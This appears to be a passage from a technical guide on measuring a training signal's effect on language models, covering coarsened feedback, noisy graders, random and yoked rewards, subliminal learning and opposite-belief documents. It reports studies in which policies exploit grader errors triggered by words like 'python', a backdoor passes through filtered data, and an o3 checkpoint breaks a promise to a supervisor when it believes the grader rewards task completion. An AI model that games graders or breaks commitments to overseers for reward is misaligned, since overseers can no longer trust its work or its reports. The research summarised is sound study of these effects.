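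Using fewer examples keeps the signal both detailed and true, but the model trains on fewer requests. Error types for 15,000 corrections and evenly split verdicts on 60,000 have the same total entropy, 60,000 bits, but there is no reason to expect the same result from them, because the smaller set covers a quarter as many situations. A ladder is used to test only how much detail each example needs.

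### Reading the curve

Suppose the five arms, ordered from the written corrections down to the constant, score 69%, 69%, 66%, 62% and 61% on the test tasks, and repeated runs of the same arm typically differ by about one percentage point.

The scores stay level when the error type replaces the written correction. This plateau means the wording added nothing the model could use beyond the type of error, though the wording may have contained more. Given the request, the faulty formula and the words "overlooked special case", the editing model may work out by itself that blank rows are the problem. A weaker editing model might need the detail, and the plateau might then vanish. A developer who wants to claim that the wording has no effect at all also needs an equivalence test, which checks whether any effect is smaller than a size named in advance.

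The drop from 69% to 66% comes from merging types into groups, so the differences between types within a group were useful. The next drop, from 66% to 62%, means that the kind of fault matters, as well as whether there was one. The last one-point difference, between the verdict and the constant, is too small to interpret. Most of the channel's influence therefore depends on knowing what was wrong. This developer could stop storing the full text but would lose a lot by keeping only thumbs up and thumbs down.

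A drop could reflect how many distinctions were lost or which ones. To separate these, the developer can add an arm with the same entropy (2 bits) but a different grouping, for example by randomly assigning the 16 types to four groups of four. If the meaningful groups score 66% and the random ones 62%, the useful information lies in what the types in each group have in common, and the number of bits explains little.

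Coarsening can also replace deletion in the design with held-out skill regions. Six randomly chosen regions keep their written corrections, and the other six get the constant version. Both halves keep the same requests and number of examples, so the developer doesn't need to invent neutral data. Spillover between regions remains a problem.

### Less detail in training, better results afterwards

In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) in effect ran a coarsening test with two versions of the signal. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, to play ten short text games in a row, such as guessing a hidden number or word. All ten games share a hidden regularity. In one case, every hidden number comes from the same set of three, so a player who notices this can solve later games almost at once.

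After each game the model received a message. In the coarse version the message gave only the result, and in the detailed version it gave the result and the correct answer. The researchers trained three models for each combination of two message types and two kinds of prompt, twelve in all, and tested every model with both message types. The scores are total rewards over ten games, where 10 is roughly the maximum:

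| Messages in training | Tested with answers revealed | Tested with results only |
|---|---|---|
| Answers revealed | 8.94 | 8.43 |
| Results only | 9.04 | 8.90 |

Models trained with less detail did at least as well in both tests. When the test revealed the answers, they led by 0.10 points, which was within the variation between runs. When it gave only results, they led by 0.46, nearly three times the standard error. Models trained on the detailed messages lost 0.51 points when the test withheld the answers, while the others lost only 0.15. A likely reason is that the models trained on detailed messages learned to depend on information that was always there, while the others learned to draw conclusions from their own play.

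A developer who tested the models only with answers revealed would have found a plateau and wrongly concluded that the detail was harmless. Testing each arm under every version of the signal avoids this mistake, at least when the signal can appear in the prompt during use.

The result doesn't carry over directly to ratings or rewards, because Mittal and colleagues changed the text that the model read between games and kept the reward objective the same. The extra detail was also often redundant, since revealing the answer helped only when the player had failed to guess the number.

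### Needed for learning, unnecessary for performing

Sometimes a signal matters a great deal in training and hardly at all afterwards. Terpin and D'Andrea (2025) report a clear case in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*. In a water tank, a reinforcement learning program controlled the rotation of a cylinder in a stream. Its reward was the change in drag, the force of the water on the cylinder. One task was to increase the drag, and the other was to reduce it.

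In half of the training runs, the program received a live map of the flow behind the cylinder. In the others it had to manage without the map, but it still received the drag reading, the motor speed and its own previous command. There were ten runs of an hour for each condition:

| Condition | Increase in drag | Reduction in drag |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the flow map | 25.5% | 32.4% |
| Trained without it | 1.8% | 31.4% |
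| Recorded movements replayed blind | 23.2% | 32.1% |

Without the map, none of the ten runs learned to increase the drag well. But when the researchers recorded the movements of a program that had trained with the map and played them back as a fixed sequence, with no observations, the drag rose by almost as much as the program itself had raised it. So the map was needed to learn the successful behaviour, at least within an hour of training, but not to carry it out.

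Terpin and D'Andrea attribute the difference between the tasks to a delay in the physics. After the program began to act, the drag fell at first in 94.4% of the recorded attempts, and in 96.1% of those that ended in a lasting increase. Early readings therefore favour the successful behaviour when the program is trained to reduce drag, but count against it when the program is trained to increase drag. In the second case, the map may help the program get past this stage. The experiment doesn't establish which part of the learning process used the map.

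A developer therefore learns little about a signal's influence in training by removing it from the finished system. Even if the office assistant performs equally well with or without user feedback during the conversation, the corrections could still have been essential to its training. The experiment also shows that coarsening the signal by one step can severely harm performance on one goal without affecting another, even when the two goals differ only in the sign of the reward. A curve averaged over twelve skill regions could hide similar differences between regions, so each region is worth plotting separately.

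The blind replay is a limited test of what the behaviour requires. It worked when the water had settled into similar conditions before each attempt, and the researchers did not disturb the flow. The live program also kept a small advantage when the task was to increase drag.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The right-or-wrong version of a signal often comes from an automatic grader, and then the arm contains noise as well as coarseness. For reinforcement learning, there is a simple measure of how much a grader's errors weaken the signal. Call the probability that the grader accepts a right answer the true-positive rate, TPR, and the probability that it accepts a wrong one the false-positive rate, FPR. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

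$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,c = \text{FPR} + Jc$$

If a share p of a GRPO group is right, the group's average expected reward is FPR + Jp. Subtracting it, as GRPO does, leaves J(1 − p) for a right answer and −Jp for a wrong one. With a perfect grader, the same subtraction leaves 1 − p and −p. The false-positive rate has cancelled, and the errors have multiplied every push on the weights by J. A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has

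$$J = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$$

so the average push is 70% of its normal size. At J = 0 the reward has no relation to correctness, and below zero it favours wrong answers.

If half the answers are right, each verdict from this grader carries on average about 0.40 bits of information about correctness, compared with 1 bit for a perfect grader. The model can still learn because the errors partly average out over thousands of groups, so this kind of noise mainly slows training.

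GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which grader errors change, so the same error rates weaken the push more on hard tasks. For the same grader and a large group, the push is 70% of its clean value when half the answers are right, but 47% when only one in ten is.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of grader errors and found that J predicts the direction of learning fairly well when the errors are random, meaning they depend only on whether the answer is right. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B began at 4.8% on a set of mathematics problems. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards and 72.0% when the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions (J = 0.2). When they reversed half of the rewards (J = 0), the model did not learn.

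Even when errors are random, J omits much that affects the result. In the same study, another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4. In experiments on writing code, models scored 20.8 without errors. With J at 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of good programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of bad ones. Results also depend on how the errors are distributed. Reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of the groups of answers lowered scores by less than two points, while reversing 10% of the individual rewards lowered them by three to nearly five.

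The formula fails when the policy can learn to trigger the errors. For example, a grader might be perfect except that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, which 1% of wrong answers contain at the start of training. J is then 0.99. But a wrong answer with the phrase gets full marks every time, so training makes the phrase more common, and the false-positive rate climbs until J is close to zero. In one experiment of this type, a planted grader error that rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A similar error for answers that open with "Certainly" halted progress at 64.3%. When the error occurred only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

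Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and some Qwen models have improved even with random rewards, where J is zero. A ladder should therefore include measurements of J on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. If J has fallen, lost detail may explain little of a drop in the right-or-wrong arm.

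### Changes in the amount of learning

Coarsening rewards also changes their numerical spread, which can act like a change of learning rate. Suppose the developer turns the four groups into rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, all equally common. Their standard deviation is 0.37. If the top group instead gets 1 and the rest get 0, the signal carries less information, but its standard deviation rises by 16%, to 0.43. An algorithm that does not normalize rewards will then make correspondingly larger updates to the weights. The simplest remedy is to rescale the rewards in every arm to the same standard deviation. A more thorough one is to tune the learning rate separately for each arm and compare the best results.

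Dividing by the standard deviation of the group, as GRPO does, solves the problem of scale and creates a worse one. Coarse rewards produce more tied groups, whose identical rewards give GRPO no update. If the policy is right 95% of the time and each group has eight answers, the probability of a tie under a right-or-wrong reward is

$$0.95^8 + 0.05^8 \approx 0.66$$

The policy learns nothing from about two thirds of the groups. At a success rate of 50%, the figure would be under 1%, so the problem appears late in training or on easy tasks.

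A finer reward avoids nearly all of these ties. If half the right answers get a slightly lower grade for clumsy style, only about 0.5% of the groups are tied. The arm with finer rewards then gets almost three times as many updates, and it might score higher just because it trained more.

These additional updates may also teach the model the wrong thing. In a group with four answers at 1 and four at 0.9, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as in a group with four at 1 and four at 0. A minor difference in style therefore affects the weights as strongly as the difference between right and wrong. If the arm with finer rewards does worse on a test of correctness, this is one possible reason.

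The developer should therefore record the share of tied groups in each arm and compare the arms after the same number of groups have produced an update in each. Training the coarse arm for longer makes these numbers equal but uses more requests. Discarding tied groups and sampling new requests, as the DAPO system does, also keeps the number of updates equal, but it shifts training towards requests on which the policy is inconsistent.

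The comparison fails at the coarsest level, where the reward is constant. Every response in a group gets the same reward, so the policy barely moves. The difference between the right-or-wrong arm and the constant arm then includes any effect of the updates themselves. A random reward avoids this because it keeps the updates going without providing information.

Changes in length and format can also mislead in fine-tuning. An editing model that reads a 40-word correction may write longer answers than one that reads a two-word label, and the trained model may copy the length. If the test favours long answers, the written corrections will seem more valuable than they are. The developer can check this by giving the same error type both as a short label and as a full sentence with fixed wording. Both forms contain 4 bits, so any difference between the scores comes from the format.

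### Detail that survives the coarsening

Coarsening the signal works only if the remaining data doesn't reveal the removed detail. For example, if the developer replaces "the formula should skip blank rows" with "wrong" but keeps the user's next message, "you forgot the blank rows again", the model can still learn the correction from that message. File names, timestamps and the order of the examples can also reveal removed details, for instance if staff saved the corrections sorted by error type.

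To look for such leaks, the developer can train one small classifier to predict the error type from everything the editing model receives in the right-or-wrong arm, and another to predict it from only the request, the answer and the verdict. Both will beat chance, because the request and the faulty answer give hints about the error. If the first classifier does better than the second, another field contains some of the removed detail.

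A classifier or a human reader can still miss information that affects a model. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect and tests it further. A teacher model, instructed to be obsessed with cats, continues lists of random numbers. A filter deletes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model then trains on the remaining lists without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat, far more often than before its training.

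The filtered data contained nothing about animals, but its numbers still varied, and the instruction had slightly changed which ones the teacher chose. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within the answers destroyed the effect in the original experiments. Shuffling is a coarsening step, because it keeps the numbers and discards their order, and the result suggests that the order was essential.

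Researchers disagree about the mechanism. One proposal was that a model's output layer links certain numbers to certain words, such as "087" to "owl", so that raising the probability of one also raises the other. Later experiments showed that the effect can occur without such links. In those experiments, most of the effect came from a small share of places where the biased teacher chose a different number than an unbiased model would have. Nief and colleagues report that leaving those places out of training eliminated the effect.

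Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the connection between the animal and the numbers is meaningful or an accident of the weights. They added random noise to the weights and used the same altered model as teacher and student. The shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model, whereas the noise should have weakened a connection that depended on meaning. An accidental connection would also explain why the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights. They don't claim that such accidents are the only cause.

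The effect is fragile in other ways. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A number called the rank sets the size of that addition. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction before a conversation. One student said "wolf" in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same in training and testing, but in only 12.9% when the test used an empty one, not far above the 8.9% before training. A test with a different system prompt from the one used in training could easily have missed the effect.

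Using a student from a different model family reduces the transfer but doesn't eliminate it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested this with a million number lists from a Qwen model that favored cats. A Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and a Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is also possible when the teacher's answers cover a broad range of topics. Answers to office requests do cover such a range.

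Preferences for animals would hardly matter in the office assistant, but skills can also pass through the channel. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), student models got better at counting letters and acquired a backdoor (a hidden reaction to a trigger), though these results also depended on the exact set-up.

A coarsening ladder is safest when every version coarser than the written correction uses a fixed list of symbols. A label from a list of 16 can convey at most 4 bits, whatever the model or person choosing it intended. If a language model summarised each correction in its own words, the summary might seem to give only the error type but contain far more information. The editing model's quirks will reach the trained model either way, but they also reach it in the constant arm, so they largely cancel when the developer compares the arms.

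## Random, yoked and reversed signals

Withholding a channel, or coarsening it until every answer gets the same reward, removes the channel's information and also stops the office assistant's weights from changing, because they change only when rewards differ. The assistant then loses any benefit from practising answers and reading office requests, which might have improved it even if the rewards were uninformative.

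Three controls keep the training going and change only the signal:

| Control | What replaces the real signal | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Coin flips | Prompts, algorithm, length of training | Number and timing of rewards, answers practised |
| Yoked | Rewards that another copy earned | The above, plus the number and timing of rewards | Answers practised |
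| Reversed | The same signal with the opposite content | Topic, volume and style of the data | How believable each version is |

### Rewards by coin flip

The simplest control flips a coin for each answer. Few groups are tied, so almost all of them still produce an update. But a wrong answer is as likely to earn the reward as a right one. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, state this formally. If R is the reward, C is whether the answer is correct, X is the prompt and H is the training so far, then

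$$I(R; C \mid H, X) = 0$$

The proof works because training does not use the answer key, so changing the key would not change any training step. This holds only if nobody uses test scores to decide when to stop training or which run to keep.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that such training can make a model better at mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps, using a different reward rule in each arm. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

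| An answer earned the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| it was correct | 29.1 points |
| it matched the original model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| it matched a known wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| a coin flip came up heads | 21.4 points |
| it put something in the box for the final result | 13.8 points |

Rewarding answers at random with a probability of 0.1%, 30% or 70%, instead of 50%, produced similar gains at different speeds. At 0%, all answers in a group received the same reward, so there were no updates and the model did not change. Reading problems and writing answers therefore had no effect without updates.

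Other models benefited much less from random rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse, although correct rewards clearly improved the OLMo models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller relative of the main model, began to improve only after about 100 steps and gained just 4.9 points on AMC, a second set of mathematics problems.

### The dispute over the cause

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how far one round of GRPO updates can move a token's probability. If the algorithm stops pushing a token up once its probability has grown by a factor of 1.2, a token that starts at 2% reaches the limit at 2.4%. A token that starts at 90% is never clipped this way, because its limit would be 108%. Over thousands of random pushes, this difference could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

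In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such tendency was to reason in Python code without running it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, but this explains only part of the 21.4-point gain. If both kinds of answer had kept their accuracy, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 points, and a rise to 100% less than 12. Roughly 10 points must have come from something else, such as higher accuracy on both kinds of answer.

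In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025), Chen, Li and colleagues rejected the clipping explanation. They calculated an upper bound on the bias that clipping introduces and concluded that clipping gives the model no useful signal under random rewards. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's answers less varied, but less variety alone did not reliably improve performance. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. Oertell and colleagues, whom they cite, found no consistent improvement from random rewards and in some cases a decline.

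Chen and colleagues propose that the result depends on how strong the model already is. If six of eight answers are wrong, a fair coin rewards three wrong answers on average, but if only two are wrong, it rewards one. Misplaced rewards therefore do less damage to a stronger model, which is more likely to improve.

Another explanation is contamination, where the model had already memorised the test problems. Yan, Li and colleagues argued in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieve stored answers. When they gave models only part of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed signs of having memorised the rest, but Llama and OLMo models did not. During training with incorrect rewards, the Qwen model got better at predicting the answers to these problems but worse at predicting the full text. The researchers could also strengthen or weaken the effect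 by scaling certain components in the model's middle layers up or down.

Yan and colleagues selected memorised problems for these tests of the network by taking the ones that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. This is a weakness, because a problem that the model had really learned to solve would also fit that description. On LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of contamination, accuracy still rose slightly, and the same problems improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. They suggest that the model had learned to present its solutions in a better format.

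Results on newer problems partly support the contamination account. Shao and colleagues tested their models on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems are more recent than the models' training data. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. On the 2024 competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and found lasting gains only with correct rewards.

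Mao and colleagues then obtained gains from random rewards on arithmetic problems that they had generated themselves, so memorised test answers can't account for every case. They used two saved versions of a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model. The earlier version came from the end of its main pretraining, and the later one had trained on a further 5 billion tokens of selected, higher-quality text. Each version wrote a set of answers, and both versions then trained on both sets with identical random rewards. There were 16 runs for each combination:

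| Answers written by | Version trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets. Within each set, the same wrong answers earned rewards for both versions, so the number of misplaced rewards cannot explain the difference. The model being trained must also matter. This doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, whose argument concerns models that train on their own answers.

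Mao and colleagues then replaced each question with random tokens and trained another version of the OLMo model, which started at 20.5%. In one arm, the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, and the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. In the other arm, the whole prompt was random tokens, and every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction appears to have been enough to make the model write in the style of a worked solution, and some of the random updates then strengthened that behaviour. Clay and colleagues had found something similar with real prompts. Under random rewards, a Qwen2.5-Math model improved on MATH when it trained on mathematics problems but hardly at all when it trained on ordinary chat requests.

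The best of 32 runs is a poor guide to the typical result, which is much weaker. Picking that run by its test score also uses the answer key, which the proof about random rewards rules out. Across twelve saved versions from the later stage of OLMo's training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three versions. The 26.8-point average gain came mainly from four of eight runs.

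Memorised answers probably explain much of the original result on MATH-500, but no single explanation covers all the experiments. A developer can't use another model's results to predict what random rewards will do to their own, so they have to run the random arm on the model they want to study.

### What the 7.7 points measure

Correct rewards added 29.1 points and random rewards added 21.4. The difference of 7.7 points estimates the gain from basing rewards on correct answers instead of assigning them at random, given this algorithm, these problems and 300 steps. A developer who simply deleted the training stage would lose all 29.1 points and might wrongly attribute the whole loss to the correctness of the rewards.

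The sizes of the separate gains are in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised several studies of this kind for comparing trained models with starting scores that were too low. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary by the chip company's research team, gives the disputed starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as 64.3% instead of 49.4%, which would shrink the gains to 14.2 points for correct rewards and 6.5 for random ones. The model's score also depends heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the researchers who reported the random-reward gains, describes an irrelevant prompt that improved the untrained model's MATH-500 result by 19.4%.

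This criticism doesn't affect the 7.7-point difference, because both arms started from the same score, which cancels in the subtraction. This is a good reason to compare a channel with a random version of itself rather than with the untrained model. But the estimate is imprecise. Even if we ignore differences between training runs, the 95% interval with 500 test problems is about 2 to 13 points, treating the two scores as independent.

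The gap between the results of correct and random rewards may also misstate the value of the information. Random rewards worked more slowly than the other signals, so the gap depends on when training stops. If both arms strengthen the same existing habit, the subtraction removes that shared gain, even though correct rewards might have produced it without any help from chance. In a model that gains nothing from random rewards, the gap would include the entire improvement from the same answer key.

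The number of updates can differ too, because a policy that is nearly always right gets many tied groups under correct rewards and hardly any under coin flips. A developer can fix this by shuffling the real rewards among the answers in each group. This preserves the number of rewards in each group and removes only the connection between a reward and a particular answer.

### A twin with someone else's rewards

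A policy that learns from real rewards earns more of them as it improves, but a policy trained on shuffled rewards may not. A yoked control removes this difference by giving a second copy of the policy the same rewards as the first, in the same order, whatever it answers. The two copies must use different random seeds when they write their answers, because otherwise they would start by writing identical answers and the copied rewards would be accurate for both.

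The psychologists Seligman and Maier used a yoked control in a 1967 experiment in which they gave pairs of dogs electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end each shock by pressing a panel. Its partner received the same number of shocks, of the same length, but had a panel that did nothing. A day later, the dogs that had been able to end the shocks learned to escape from a new box as easily as dogs that had never been shocked, but most of their partners did not.

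Church criticised yoked designs in 1964. The two animals in a pair differ as individuals, and each shock ends at the moment that suits the animal that controls it. This creates a bias that testing more pairs does not remove. Copies of a language model avoid this bias because they start out identical.

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) gave copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, a two-turn game with a choice of A or B on each turn. For the copy with control, the sequence "B, then A" earned a reward with probability 0.9 and any other sequence with probability 0.1. The yoked copy received the rewards that the copy with control earned. Both copies lost 0.2 in reward for starting with B, as a stand-in for the effort of pressing the panel. Schulz updated each copy 64 times, using eight plays per update.

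Schulz then tested how fast the copies learned a new version of the game with different answer tokens. To keep the earlier training from affecting the test in other ways, he cleared the prompt, reset the optimiser, and standardised the scale of the trained weights, because that scale can affect learning speed without affecting answers. He measured each copy's average improvement over its own starting level during 32 further updates, in points of expected reward after costs, and averaged the results over all four possible target sequences.

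The copies with control gained 4.02 points more than their yoked twins (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16), and the difference was positive in all eight pairs. If control had no effect, all 256 possible patterns of signs would be equally likely. Only two are as extreme as the result, so the p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. Both groups reached the same level after 16 updates, so control changed how fast they improved but not their final performance. The effect was 3.02 points when Schulz repeated the experiment from eight independently trained starting models and 3.90 points in a model about three times as large.

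However, the twins had practised different answers, even though they received the same rewards. The copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of their 4,096 plays, and the yoked copies in only 634. Because their answers had no effect on their rewards, the yoked copies mainly learned to avoid the cost, and answered "A, then A" in 2,369 plays. The advantage might therefore come from practising one sequence consistently.

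Two further arms helped to measure this. In the first, reference copies trained only on a second game, which every other copy also trained on in exactly the same way. The reference copies learned the new task about as fast as the yoked copies, which were ahead by 0.56 points (interval −0.22 to 1.50). So lacking control did little harm, and the advantage came mostly from having it. In the second arm, a clone trained on the answers that a copy with control had given, but without the individual rewards. The clone gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, compared with 3.81 for the copies with control. Practice could therefore account for nearly 90% of the benefit, although the clone used a different training method.

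In Experiment 2, Schulz removed the difference in answers by writing them all out before training, so both twins trained on identical sequences in the same order. In each update, two of the eight plays contained "B, then A". One twin always received rewards for exactly those two plays, while the other received rewards for two plays chosen without regard to the answers. Schulz included no penalty, because one that depended on the answer would have given the second twin's answers a consequence.

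This time the new task had three options, three turns and a different format. The copies whose rewards followed the answers gained 8.67 points more than their partners (interval 7.71 to 9.45) and were ahead in all 16 pairs. We can't compare the 8.67 points directly with the 4.02 points, because the 8.67 points measure the probability of the correct sequence over the first eight updates.

This is much better evidence that the connection between answers and rewards matters in itself. But the twins still differ in how their weights are pushed. Rewards that always follow the same answer push the weights repeatedly in one direction, while scattered rewards push them in many. Schulz leaves open whether any consistent push would have the same effect. The copies with consistent rewards also began the new task 2.92 points ahead. The measure subtracts this head start, but a higher start can also change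 the speed of learning. The models were also small, only part of their weights were trained, and the games they played were simple.

A test of present behaviour can miss a channel's influence. For two of the four targets in Experiment 1, the copies with control started 2.36 and 0.88 points behind their twins but led by 9.66 and 12.21 points after four updates. Schulz could predict this advantage from the weights by calculating how a small training step would change each copy's answers. When he gave both twins the same response to training and left only their starting answers different, the predicted advantage almost vanished.

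If this also happens in large models, a noisy grader might slow learning even in the next round of training, because its rewards depend only partly on the answers, to the degree measured by J. Schulz proposes to test this in a real training run by randomly reassigning the rewards for a growing share of the prompts.

### Opposite documents

A developer can replace a reward with a coin flip or a copied reward because a reward is a number attached to an answer. A document has no such number, so the developer would have to change the text itself. Scrambling the words would make the text bad as well as uninformative, and substituting a document about something else would change the topic. But the developer can write a second document that makes the opposite claim and is otherwise as similar as possible.

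Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research used such documents in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) to study reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developer's intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers changed models' beliefs about what the grader and the developer prefer by fine-tuning the models on invented articles and papers that state these preferences as fact. They used fine-tuning rather than prompting because a capable model might disbelieve claims in its prompt or recognise a test.

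One set of documents is not enough. Suppose the documents state that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of processing a list in Python, and the model begins to write more of them. It may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like list comprehensions, or it may write them more often simply because it has just read so much about them. The companion article, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore sets out a comparison of two copies. In the documents for one copy, the grader prefers list comprehensions and the developer prefers for-loops, the longer alternative. For the other copy, the preferences are swapped. The measure is

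$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

f is a feature such as list comprehensions, ¬f is its opposite, and the rate is how often the model's output has f rather than ¬f. G is the grader, D is the developer, and the subscripts show what each one prefers, according to the documents.

A simple model shows what the subtraction removes. Let b be the original rate, s the effect of reading about the topic, g the pull of the grader's preference and d the pull of the developer's. If these effects simply add up, then

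$$(b + s + g - d) - (b + s - g + d) = 2(g - d)$$

The starting rate and the effect of the topic cancel, as does the effect of the amount of training if both copies read the same number of documents. The remaining gap shows how much more one party influences the model than the other. A gap of zero could mean that neither party influences the model or that both influence it equally.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The documents claimed either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse:

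| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Broke the promise in 40% of runs | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often. The researchers suspect this is because all the documents discuss honesty, which reminds the model of it. A developer who used only the documents that favour finishing the task, and compared the result with the original model, would have concluded that the grader's preference for finishing made the model more honest. Comparing the two opposing sets of documents with each other avoids this mistake.

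On 14 sets of coding tests, the grader gap for matters of style also tended to grow during o3's training, although the amount varied by test. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the gap stayed fairly flat. If the late version had simply learned more from any document, much as Schulz's copies with control learned faster from later training, the gaps between other parties should have grown as well.

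The researchers checked the measure on models whose preferences they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to side with the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it was trained to side with. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained another version to cheat on tests for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

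Using opposite documents still leaves some asymmetries between the two copies. Subtracting one copy's result from the other's cancels the effect of the topic only if that effect is equally strong in both, and the two pulls are comparable only if the model finds both versions equally believable. For example, a claim that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty is more plausible than a claim that it wants tasks finished at any cost. If the model absorbs the more plausible version more fully, part of the gap between the copies comes from the difference in plausibility.

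The limits at 0% and 100% can also distort the gap. In the promise test, however, the late gap is about five times the early one in percentage points and nearly six times in log-odds, which have no such limits, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the growth.

In reinforcement learning, an arm that rewards wrong answers can differ from one that rewards right answers in more than the direction of the reward. When Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers, the score still rose by 24.1 points, more than it did when coin flips decided the reward. For the wrong-answer arm, they kept only the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. This arm therefore used a different set of problems from the right-answer arm, and it rewarded answers that the model already tended to give.

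The office assistant's developer could build a closer match from a harmless preference. They could train one copy of the assistant on corrections that ask for the day first in dates, and a second copy on the same corrections with "day" and "month" swapped. Any difference in how the two copies write dates then comes from the content of the corrections. But if the original assistant already puts the month first in 95% of its answers, the month-first corrections can change very little, and nearly all of the difference will come from the day-first copy. The developer should therefore report how much each copy changed from the original, as well as the difference between them.

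## Text canaries and proof that data was trained on

Most of the experiments so far compare at least two trained models. An author who suspects that a company trained on their articles can't train a second model, and a developer who has just spent months on a large model often can't either. Both can still test a channel if, before training began, they planted canaries, which are artificial training examples that each contain a randomly chosen tag. Instead of comparing two models, they can compare how one model responds to the chosen tags and to tags that could have been chosen but weren't. Methods that examine ordinary text after training lack this randomized comparison.

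### Why a low loss is weak evidence

Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The most common clue is the loss, because a model usually predicts a text better after training on it. The simplest test classifies every text with a loss below some threshold as training data. Its true-positive rate is the share of training texts it identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of other texts it wrongly flags.

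Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no membership inference test can prove that a company trained on an ordinary article. To convince a judge, the article's author must show that the test would rarely give a positive result for a developer who had not used the article. That requires knowing what loss the article would get from models the same company trained on the same data without the article. The author doesn't know the data or the training recipe, and couldn't afford to train the models anyway.

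Researchers have tried several substitutes, such as running the test on other articles that the model can't have seen. Zhang and colleagues give an example where this fails. Suppose that randomness in training gives the author's article a loss of 0 in half of all models that never trained on it and a loss of 1 in the other half, while every other unseen article gets a loss of 1. A test that flags any article with a loss below 0.5 raises no false alarms on the other articles, but it wrongly flags the author's article as training data half the time.

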